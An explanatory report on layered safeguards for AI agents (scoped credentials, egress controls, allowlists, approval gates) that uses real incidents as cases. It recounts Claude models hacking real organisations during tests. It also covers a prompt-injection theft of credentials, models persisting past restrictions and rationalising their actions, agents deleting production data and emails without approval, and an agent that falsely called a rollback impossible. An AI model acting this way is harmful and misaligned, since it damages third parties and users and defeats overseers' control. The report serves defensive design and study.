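# Designing AI agent deployments so that one mis-specified instruction cannot cause harm

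## What is a mis-specified instruction, and what can stand behind it?

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model works on a task by calling tools, such as a shell, a browser or a database, with little step-by-step direction from a person. Because these tools carry out the model's commands, an agent that misreads a request may delete files, approve a payment or log in to somebody else's computer, whereas a chatbot would produce a bad paragraph. Agents have already destroyed live company data, including at the software firm PocketOS.

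A mis-specified instruction is one that is false, incomplete, ambiguous or too broad, so that following it can cause harm its author did not want. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cybersecurity agencies from five countries list the ability to pursue underspecified objectives among the features that distinguish agents from earlier language-model systems. The agencies also call the misreading of human intent a common risk, but give no rate for it. People use agents so that they don't have to spell everything out, so better wording alone will never close every gap. A deployment therefore also needs layers, which are safeguards that can each stop or limit a harmful action even when the others have failed.

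### The path of one tool call

Suppose an engineer at a small retailer tells an agent, "Remove the test accounts from the customer database." Several steps come between that instruction and any change to the database, and a layer of protection can act at each one.

The instruction first reaches the harness, the software around the model that builds its prompt, runs its tool calls and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, assembles a prompt. It combines standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the file and network permissions, and rules on when to ask the user before running a command, then puts the user's message last. The model receives all of this as text. The wording can make the model less likely to request a harmful action, but it cannot block the request. The description of the permissions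 also may not match the actual permissions.

The model then returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and a set of arguments. Here it might name the database tool and supply a delete command. Training and classifiers can influence this output. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the request is only text, and that the developer's code, not the model, carries out the operation. Before that happens, the harness can check the request against an action allowlist (a list of permitted operations, with everything else refused), hold it at an approval gate until a person agrees, or show it to a monitor (a separate program, model or person that watches the agent's actions). Tools that the model's vendor runs on its own servers, such as web search, are an exception. The developer usually sees those calls only after they have finished, so the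 main decision is whether to switch the tool on.

If the harness lets the delete command through, it runs the command, perhaps inside a sandbox that limits which files, processes and networks the agent's code can reach. An egress control, a rule enforced outside the agent that limits which external systems it may contact, can still block the connection. The command also needs a credential, the key or token that the database accepts as proof of authority. A scoped credential permits only named operations on named resources, so a token for the test accounts table does not give access to the customers table. Finally, the database can reject the command, cap the number of rows one command may delete, or keep deleted rows for a month.

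The harness appends each tool result to the prompt and queries the model again until the model stops requesting tools. Bolin notes that a single user message can lead to hundreds of calls. A wrong sentence at the start stays in the prompt for all of them.

### Five ways an instruction goes wrong

| Kind of error | Invented instruction | How harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim about the environment | "This is the practice copy, so change whatever you like." | The connection leads to the live system. |
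| A missing boundary | "Find out why the supplier's invoices arrive late." | Nothing rules out a search of the supplier's own server. |
| A gap in a list of prohibitions | "Tidy the records, but do not delete any." | Overwriting a record with blanks breaks no rule. |
| A wrong target | "Wipe the disk on server 14." | The author meant server 41. |
| A goal too broad for the access given | "Keep storage costs down," to an agent with administrator rights | Deleting the backups lowers the costs. |

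These errors need different remedies. More detail would have helped with the late invoices, but the order to wipe server 14 is already clear and complete, so an agent has no reason to question it unless something on the server looks out of place. A list of prohibitions fails in cases its author did not imagine, even though the author did think about limits.

The fifth error is a mismatch between an instruction and the agent's permissions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and might disable security updates because they cause restarts. An agent with the same goal but no rights over updates could do no worse than recommend disabling them. The operator can therefore fix this error by narrowing either the goal or the agent's access.

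A single prompt can contain several errors. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the prompt falsely stated that there was no internet access and set no limit on where to look. Claude models went on to break into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic later advised its testing partners, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), to state the targets, permitted actions and network limits, and to phrase each limit as an order. If someone leaves the network open by mistake, the order "You should not access the internet" still applies, but the statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false, and a model that relies on it may take a real system for a simulated one.

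### Injected instructions and disobedient models

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Those instructions come from an outsider, whereas a mis-specified instruction comes from someone authorised to give it. The distinction is not always clear, because agents are supposed to change course in response to what they read. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent finds that the issue depends on another one and summarises both, which is what the user would have wanted. The paper distinguishes this from an injection by where the new input came from and how far it changes the task. A filter that checks where input came from does little to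 stop a mis-specified instruction, because the instruction comes from the agent's legitimate user.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a company researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step that sent credentials to an outsider. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs, though a result from one prompt in one exercise is not a general rate. Anthropic's explanation does apply more generally. The company's defences in the model use the user's intent as their reference point, and here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network traffic would have stopped the theft.

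A model can also cause harm by acting against a sound instruction. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, without being asked to escape. A rough test for mis-specification is whether faithfully following the instruction, as a sensible person would read it, would have caused the harm. The test does not always give one answer. In a later assessment of its evaluation incidents, Anthropic found biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, in addition to the false statement in the prompt. Correcting the prompt would have removed only one of the causes.

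One layer may still help against all three problems, because a boundary restricts actions regardless of what caused them. Anthropic gives the example of a credential that never enters the sandbox. Nobody can extract it from there, whether the attempt starts with a careless user, a model taking an unexpected route to its goal, or an attacker. In the retailer's case, a token without permission to delete customers blocks the deletion no matter who or what prompted it.

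This works only if the harmful action differs from the permitted one in something the layer checks. If the token allows deletion in both tables, the layer won't block a deletion in the wrong one. A layer that is adequate against mistakes may also be too weak against attackers, because attackers adapt to the defenses they find.

### Blast radius and the two kinds of layer

Anthropic divides the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The second quantity, the blast radius, is the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. Training and careful wording make failure less likely, while restricting access reduces the blast radius. An operator can estimate the blast radius from the agent's tools, credentials and network rules before anyone has written an instruction, which makes it useful for guarding against errors that nobody foresaw. For example,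 a token for a table of 200 test accounts puts those accounts at risk, while an administrator's token puts the whole database at risk, and perhaps the backups too.

An agent may be able to affect more systems than its permissions cover. In a scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and over time other agents come to trust its output without checking it. A wrong result can then do damage through systems that the procurement agent has no permission to use. Agents are also being given more access. Anthropic writes that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

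A deterministic layer applies a fixed rule, such as a firewall or a permission check, and gives the same answer each time. A probabilistic layer relies on a model's or a person's judgement, so it misses some cases, and these misses add up over a long run of work. If a layer misses each harmful action independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* harmful actions gets through is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Anthropic's classifier for approving commands in its coding agent misses about 17 per cent of overeager actions, so for ten such actions the formula gives about 84 per cent. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, so this figure is only an illustration. Repeated attempts also help attackers. On a test of resistance to prompt injection, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6 per cent of the time when the attacker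 had 100 attempts and could adapt.

A deterministic layer can make the same error every time. People write its rules and can mis-specify them as easily as a prompt. For example, the open network in Anthropic's evaluations was a configuration error. A fixed rule also can't take purpose into account. If one row in a table of test accounts belongs to a paying customer, the rule can't detect that, but a monitor that reads the row might.

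Layers also differ in when they act. The six agencies recommend that humans approve important decisions beforehand, monitor the task live with the power to interrupt it, and audit and reverse actions afterwards. For the retailer, prevention means that the database refuses the command, detection means an alarm when the number of customers suddenly falls, and reversal means restoring the rows from a backup. An alarm helps only if someone can still act on it. A minute's delay hardly matters for a deletion if there is a good backup, but a backup can't undo the agent emailing a customer list to a stranger.

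Some actions destroy the evidence that detection depends on. The agencies describe a hypothetical update agent with broad write access that obeys a request to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. They advise operators to keep agents where they cannot write to logs. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, compared reliance on detection to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get in, but the next user will see the damage. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that computer systems rarely used this approach, because a clever intruder can repair the damage and erase the record of it.

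### Four principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for the design of protection mechanisms, and four of them matter most for agents. Their subject was unauthorised access, and their definition of protection excluded features that serve only to prevent mistakes. That distinction is less clear with agents. A warning box may be enough to stop a careless person, but according to Anthropic, more capable models are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal and often get round restrictions that nobody thought to write down. A safeguard against a mistake in a prompt may therefore have to withstand an agent's repeated attempts to get round it.

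Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its current task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder supported it mainly because it limits the damage from "an accident or error", which includes a mis-specified instruction. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, an agent that has to comment on GitLab issue 745 should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but should have access to nothing else in the user's session.

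The permissions an agent needs change with each request. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment. Christodorescu and colleagues propose research on software that would predict the right permissions from the task description, but an error in the description would pass straight into the permissions. An agent mistakenly told to wipe server 14 would receive a token for server 14. A limit would protect that server only if it came from another source, such as a standing list of machines that no agent may wipe.

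Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule grants it, as when a harness rejects every tool call that is missing from its allowlist. Saltzer and Schroeder argue for this default because its mistakes are easier to notice. If someone forgets to permit a needed action, the work stops and they soon find out, whereas a forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed until the dangerous action has done damage. A list of prohibitions in a prompt is a weak boundary for the same reason.

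Complete mediation requires checking authority on every access to every object, so a database should check an agent's token at each command, not just when the session opens. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns about systems that check permissions once at start-up and then rely on a stale "allow". An agent described as "sandboxed" may also have tools that the sandbox does not cover. Bolin states that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits.

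The check also has to apply at a level where the meaning of an action is recognisable. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks can hardly distinguish opening a project from deleting it. Christodorescu and colleagues point to a design that applies its rules to the browser's web requests instead, where the difference is visible. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that complete mediation had failed to thrive in ordinary computing, while least privilege and separation of privilege had become standard security practice.

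Separation of privilege means that a sensitive action requires two separately held credentials, so that no single accident or deception is enough to trigger it. For example, an agent may request the deletion of a database, but a person must approve it from a separate system. This protection fails if the agent can access the approver's credential or decide for itself whether a deletion needs approval, because one bad instruction is then enough to delete the database. The six agencies therefore leave the decision about when approval is necessary to the system's designers and operators, and they would bar agents from changing their own privileges.

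## What happened when AI labs gave their own agents wrong instructions?

Between January and July 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of four outside parties while Anthropic was testing the models' hacking skills. Anthropic published an account in July, then revised its explanation in August and again in September. The revisions concern how much of the harm came from the wrong instruction and how much from the models that followed it.

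The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on the network, by any method, to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. An outside company, Irregular, had built the environments. Anthropic reported on 30 July that its prompt told Claude the environment was a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on where to look for the flag. The internet was in fact reachable because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew.

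The prompt therefore made a false claim about the environment and left out a boundary. Anthropic also ran these models without the classifiers that block hacking by its released models, to measure what they could do unhindered. It acknowledges that this is safe only if the environment contains the models. The false claim and the decision to leave the classifiers off both depended on the belief that the network was closed. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several layers of protection at once.

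Anthropic started looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and found intrusions into three organisations in six runs. This rate, about one run in 23,500, is a poor estimate of how often a wrongly instructed agent does harm, because Anthropic did not say how many of the runs actually had an open connection, and its search missed a batch of transcripts that contained a fourth case.

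An OpenAI model hacked a real website after an outside lab mistakenly gave it live internet access, according to Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again*.

### Four intrusions

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application, but a real company had almost the same name. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took some 1,800 actions against the intended target without success, then came across the real company's website. It noted that the site was real and attacked it anyway. It downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories, deleted a user account, and stopped only when it lost access. The model attacked the same company in three other runs. In July Anthropic called this the most serious impact it had found, with stolen credentials and access to a database holding several hundred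 rows of live data. The model eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

The shared name added a third specification error, a wrong target. Somebody could have caught it by checking the fictional name against real websites. But an egress control that allowed connections only to the exercise's own machines would have stopped the attack whatever the company was called.

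Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. It planned for the fictional target to install the package. Opening an account took it hundreds of actions, and at one point it looked for money to pay for a phone number. Early in the run it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself that the internet around it was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

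PyPI's own security systems removed the package within an hour. By then 15 outside systems had run it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database. It was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out. Here too the missing layer was an egress control, which would have kept the model from publishing to the public registry by blocking access to it. PyPI's removal of the package was also a layer, but Anthropic had no part in it and could not have counted on it.

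The third model, an unreleased research model, lost its target partway through because the exercise shut the target machine down after 24 hours. It found a way onto the internet through machines in the exercise and used about 50,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) testing whether that internet was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It then scanned roughly 9,000 addresses, assumed that the machines near its old target belonged to other contestants, and broke into one company's systems. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared that company out of scope and stopped. The exercise lacked both a closed network and a rule to end the run when the target went down.

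On 9 September Anthropic disclosed the fourth case, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but a configuration error in Anthropic's harness stopped the abort command from working. It tried to abort seven more times, and between attempts it got into a third party's machine, gained administrator rights, collected more credentials, changed settings to make access easier and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its token budget. A working abort command would probably have ended the run before it affected any third party. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar severity.

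In three of the four cases, the model left the exercise only after the intended route had failed. The prompt gave it a goal but no guidance on what to do if the goal became impossible. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm beforehand that each challenge can be solved, because agents tend to look for another target when the one they were given doesn't work.

### How Anthropic's diagnosis changed

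In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, meaning a fault in the model's own aims or judgement. There was a good case for this. Every prompt contained the same false statement. A capture-the-flag exercise is an order to attack something, and its designers often include realistic details, so a realistic target is not by itself a warning sign. The models used basic techniques, pursued only the flag they had been told to find, and got out through a path that people had left open. The newest of the three models stopped on its own when it recognised a real company. Anthropic added that Mythos 5 had gone further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed, and that three unplanned incidents were not a controlled comparison.

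On 31 August Anthropic wrote that its protection had come mostly from one layer, the way the environment was set up. It said it should also have had explicit boundaries in the prompt, a procedure for verifying that a sandbox is sealed, and monitoring that can intervene during a run. In July it had attributed the fault to a misunderstanding with a partner. The August diagnosis was still operational but broader, because it faulted a design that let one misunderstanding cause the failure.

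In the spring, the company had already moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. But these measures did not cover evaluations, especially those run in other companies' environments. The August post also identified two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

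By 9 September Anthropic had taken back part of the July account. It conceded that it had made strong claims about the models' beliefs based on the beliefs stated in their output. It now described the first problem as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and the second as recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to solve its task even when this could lead to harm.

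Most of the evidence concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the run, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be real. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only three places, about 1 per cent of its actions. The copies did not see the preceding context, which included the false statement that there was no internet, so part of the gap may come from that statement rather than from any bias in the model.

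In another test, Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. At about action 70, shortly after the model had committed to the malicious package, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88 per cent of answers. By action 250 the figure was about 15 per cent, and when the model published the package, at about action 1,400, it was close to zero. The prompt's false claim was there from the start, and the model kept seeing signs that the internet was real, so the claim alone can't explain the fall. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcripts with stronger hints that the internet was real, Mythos 5's behaviour changed little.

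Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When questioned at points during its attack, it answered 89 per cent of the time that the company was real and 75 per cent of the time that it had authorisation. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation, the model answered every time that its actions were not permitted. The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, but 87 per cent of its reasoning passages treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise. For these two models, the missing boundary seems to have mattered more than the false claim about the internet. Correcting that claim might have changed little, while a list of permitted machines would have addressed their mistake directly.

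The September work also showed that the research model's restraint, the most hopeful observation from July, may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had backed off, it backed off again within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the only rewarded behaviour was to accept failure. Employees found the version without this practice much more usable, and alignment tests showed only a small difference between the two, so Anthropic released that version. It now considers the choice a mistake. In later simulated exercises with no solution inside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, against 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The absolute rates are probably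 too high, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and models that called the environment fake were correct. But the instructions can't easily explain the difference between models that faced the same scenario.

Separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had similar results. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, so no misunderstanding about the network was involved. Digital Trends reports that the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet across 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented online personas to push malicious code into a real software project. It is less certain whether newer models have really improved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the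 institute disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

The operational and alignment explanations are compatible. Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened on a closed network. Its later findings concern why the models' own judgement did not prevent the incidents once the network was open. For someone designing a deployment, it is fairly clear that closing the network matters more than improving the models' judgement. A closed network would have stopped all four models, while better judgement would have had to work in each of them separately, over runs of 10 to 34 hours.

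Everything known about the four intrusions themselves comes from Anthropic, whose models and tests are in question. Irregular has been conducting its own investigation, and Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for an initial eight weeks. METR gets access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR also published a separate review on 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked solely from Anthropic's internal risk report of August, describe their review as relatively lightweight, and note that Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Their review is therefore not an independent check on the September diagnosis.

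### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, covers cases that the company considers significantly less severe than the four intrusions. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page, run by the Philadelphia Police Department, described an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips.

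The model wrote in the form that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's report, the page contained no description of a perpetrator. The police say the form was submitted at 11.27 p.m. on 18 July. Anthropic found the submission more than two months later.

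ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes instructions that barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and submitting "anything destructive", but left it free to submit forms. Claude left the name and contact fields empty, as a ban on personal data would require. The list of prohibitions had a gap, however, because the model had to interpret whether an invented tip counted as destructive. According to Anthropic, Claude appears to have been producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. If so, a rule covering invented tips would have been enough to prevent this one, without any change in the model's aims.

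An action allowlist that let the agent open and read pages but not send anything would have blocked the submission, even if nobody had thought of police forms. It would also have limited the test, because tasks on web pages often require submitting something, even if only a search. Saved copies of the pages would have avoided this problem, since the agent could have filled in any form without a message leaving the test. The police's own system kept the tip from reaching homicide investigators by flagging it as spam, and officials did not explain why it did so.

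A second case involving a web form more closely resembles the evaluation incidents. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Claude agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form. The department processed none of them. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) adds that this happened in May and August, after practice environments had failed to load. By that account, the agents were meant to use a practice site but ended up on the live one, and the missing layer of protection was a network rule that allowed access only to the practice site.

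Most of the other cases are less clearly examples of mis-specified instructions. Bot Mutiny describes a scientific analysis for which Claude Mythos Preview needed a tool on a university's server. When the model could not reach the tool, it exploited a flaw to run commands on that server. In another case, Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the fee while working on a statistics project for an Anthropic researcher. Anthropic uses the term "persistence" for this pattern, in which the model cannot complete the task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The model is mainly at fault here, because a sensible person asked to analyse some data would not take the request as permission to run commands on somebody else's server.

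These cases are also hard to prevent with a simple network rule. If the analysis needed the tool on the university's server, a list of permitted sites would have had to include that server, which would have let the intrusion through too. Stopping it would have required a layer that checked what each request did as well as where it went. The agency itself could have refused the database query if the access token on its public dashboard had carried narrower rights.

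Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact, but it gives no basis for estimating how common they are. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the October report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed, and the share of runs in which such behaviour appeared. When Anthropic published the report, the review was still going on and was moving to a much larger pool of lower-risk transcripts.

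### Cutting off the internet

Anthropic announced in the same report that it had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This goes further than fixing the network in the hacking tests, because some evaluations had internet access by design so that Anthropic could grade Claude on real-world tasks. According to Bot Mutiny, the company has moved some public evaluations offline and stopped running others. It is also moving the agents it uses for its own work to centrally managed infrastructure with stronger containment.

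When the connection is closed, the wording of an instruction has much less effect on outsiders. The police tip could not have left the test, whatever the list of prohibitions omitted. But this protection works only if the connection is actually closed, and in the July incidents Anthropic was wrong to think it was.

The cut-off is also temporary, lasting until Anthropic confirms that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". New tooling blocked all the described cases when Anthropic tested it on them. Rijo and Stan both described the cut-off as in force on 10 October, but their accounts don't show whether it still was in December. Once Anthropic restores access, it will rely on monitoring that can miss things instead of a closed connection.

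## What do accidents at companies using agents show?

Anthropic had transcripts of its models' intrusions and could replay parts of them. When an agent damages a company's systems, the public evidence is usually limited to a post by the owner, sometimes a reply from a supplier, and news stories that draw on both. The best-documented accident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, and its hosting company, Railway, published detailed accounts that disagree on some points.

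### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane describes using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them, when it encountered a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which Railway holds a database.

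To do this, the agent needed a token, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also be used to delete volumes. The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. Nine seconds later, the production database and the backups attached to the same volume were gone. The newest backup that Crane could still find was three months old.

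It isn't clear that the instruction was mis-specified. Crane does not give the wording of the task, but a sensible person doing a routine job in staging would not have searched for a token and used it to delete a volume, so most of the fault seems to lie with the agent. The standing rules did have a gap, though. The rule the agent quoted afterwards banned destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, unless the user explicitly asked for them. The agent deleted the volume with a request to Railway, which is not a git command. Crane still reads the rule as covering the deletion, as did the agent when he questioned it, and most people would agree with them.

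Crane calls the agent's answer a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Railway confirms the token and the request, but nobody can confirm that the agent guessed. Its explanation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model produced it after the event, in reply to an accusing question. Anthropic could not rely even on what its models wrote during their runs, and an explanation written later deserves even less trust.

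Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the company's reply in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees that the agent found a token on the user's machine and that the API deleted the volume immediately. If Crane himself had deleted the volume from Railway's dashboard, he would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The API was an older route without this delay, which Railway has since added.

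The two accounts differ on whether Railway offered narrower tokens. Crane writes that every Railway token is in effect an administrator's token, and that customers have asked for scoped ones for years. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed, including one limited to a single project and environment. He says the PocketOS token was the broadest kind, with access to the whole account, but concedes that Railway's set-up process did not make the right choice obvious. A token for the staging environment alone should have kept the agent away from production. But the three kinds of token that Abdelwahab lists differ in how much of an account they cover, not in which operations they permit, so none would have given Crane the token he needed, one that could only change domains.

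Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but quotes neither company. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) found no statement from either. Crane points out that Cursor's documentation advertises guardrails that can stop tool calls from destroying production environments. He also cites a case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the order, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team then admitted to a critical bug in the mode meant to keep the agent read-only until the user approves a plan.

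A thread on Cursor's forum, *Critical incident*, helps explain how such protections can fail. It describes a different accident, in which an agent left the project it was working on and deleted the user's Documents folder. A reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, calls this a known issue. The product's protection for files outside the project applies to the agent's editing tools but not to commands it runs in a terminal. On Windows, any command the agent is allowed to run has the user's permissions across the whole disk. The PocketOS deletion was also made with a terminal command, so a safeguard on the editing tools would not have applied to it.

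### The date, the outage and the data

Later reports differ on when the deletion happened, how long PocketOS was down and what it lost. The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane writes that Railway had promoted its connection for AI agents the day before, on 23 April, and that the morning after the deletion was a Saturday. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, gives the same date. Leib calls Sunday the day after the incident, apparently counting from Crane's post on Saturday.

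Crane wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes this as a 30-hour outage. The outage was shorter than that, though nobody has published its exact length. By the time Crane posted, he had restored the three-month-old backup and his customers were working again, with large gaps in their records. The recent data was missing for about two days, until Railway recovered it on Sunday.

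On the third question, the evidence favours a full recovery. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back with all its data, and Tom's Hardware describes the restoration as apparently complete. Leib quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive restored the data within 30 minutes of learning about the problem. Crane had been publicly furious with Railway the day before and had contacted lawyers, so he had little reason to flatter it. A month later, Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study for the data security company Cyera, still reported that PocketOS had permanently lost some recent data, which fits Crane's first post but not what he said afterwards.

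The data survived because the backups still existed. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made them look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and Railway also keeps separate offsite copies in case of disaster. Crane could not have counted on either, because the documentation he quotes told customers that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The deletion still caused a weekend of emergency work. Rental firms had customers arriving to collect cars but no record of who they were, and Crane spent the Saturday helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

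### Other deletions

In July 2025, nine months before the PocketOS accident, the software investor Jason Lemkin described on X how Replit's coding agent had wiped a live database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an order to make no further changes without his permission. The agent still ran a command that destroyed records on more than a thousand executives and companies, then told him that a rollback was impossible. He tried one and it worked. The instruction was clear, so better wording would probably not have helped. But the freeze existed only in the conversation, and the agent still had the same access to the live database. In response, Replit's chief executive announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

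The deletion at DataTalks.Club, a site that runs free data courses, began with a human mistake. On 26 February 2026 its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to put a new website online with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure to match a written description. Terraform uses a "state file" to record which real servers and databases it manages. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a set-up error on a new laptop, which caused the software to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. The agent was supposed to remove duplicates.

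Once the agent had the proper state file, it followed that file and, according to Tom's Hardware, ordered Terraform to destroy everything listed there so that it could rebuild the site correctly. The file also covered the existing course platform, so both sites were destroyed. Grigorev's post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, lists the losses as two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, plus the automated snapshots he had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff restored the database in about 24 hours, after he upgraded to a support plan that adds 10 per cent to his bill.

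Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent, which carried out a reasonable operation on the wrong target. A better prompt would have helped only if he had already noticed that the two sites shared a description, whereas a lock on the database would have worked even if he hadn't. He has since added deletion protection and periodic tests that his backups can be restored.

Speed makes such errors hard to interrupt. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports on a developer whose files Claude Code allegedly deleted in September 2026. That rate is about 466 files a second, so a person watching who took ten seconds to react would have lost more than 4,000. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026), also in TechRadar, adds that the agent apologised. Whatever the developer had asked for, the agent evidently had permission to delete a very large number of files without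 approval, and no limit on the number of deletions stopped it.

Some victims do not get their data back. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026) describes an agent with access to a production server that wiped the finished edit of a television season. Months of work were lost, and the show could not air. If the report is accurate, there was no person supervising the agent and no usable copy of the edit somewhere the agent could not reach. PocketOS, Lemkin and Grigorev had each believed for a time that their data was gone for good. Their agents had been no more careful, but each got the data back because a copy had survived.

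### A lost instruction to ask first

An agent can also lose a correct instruction before the instruction is needed. Early in 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to her email. She asked it to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting emails without her approval.

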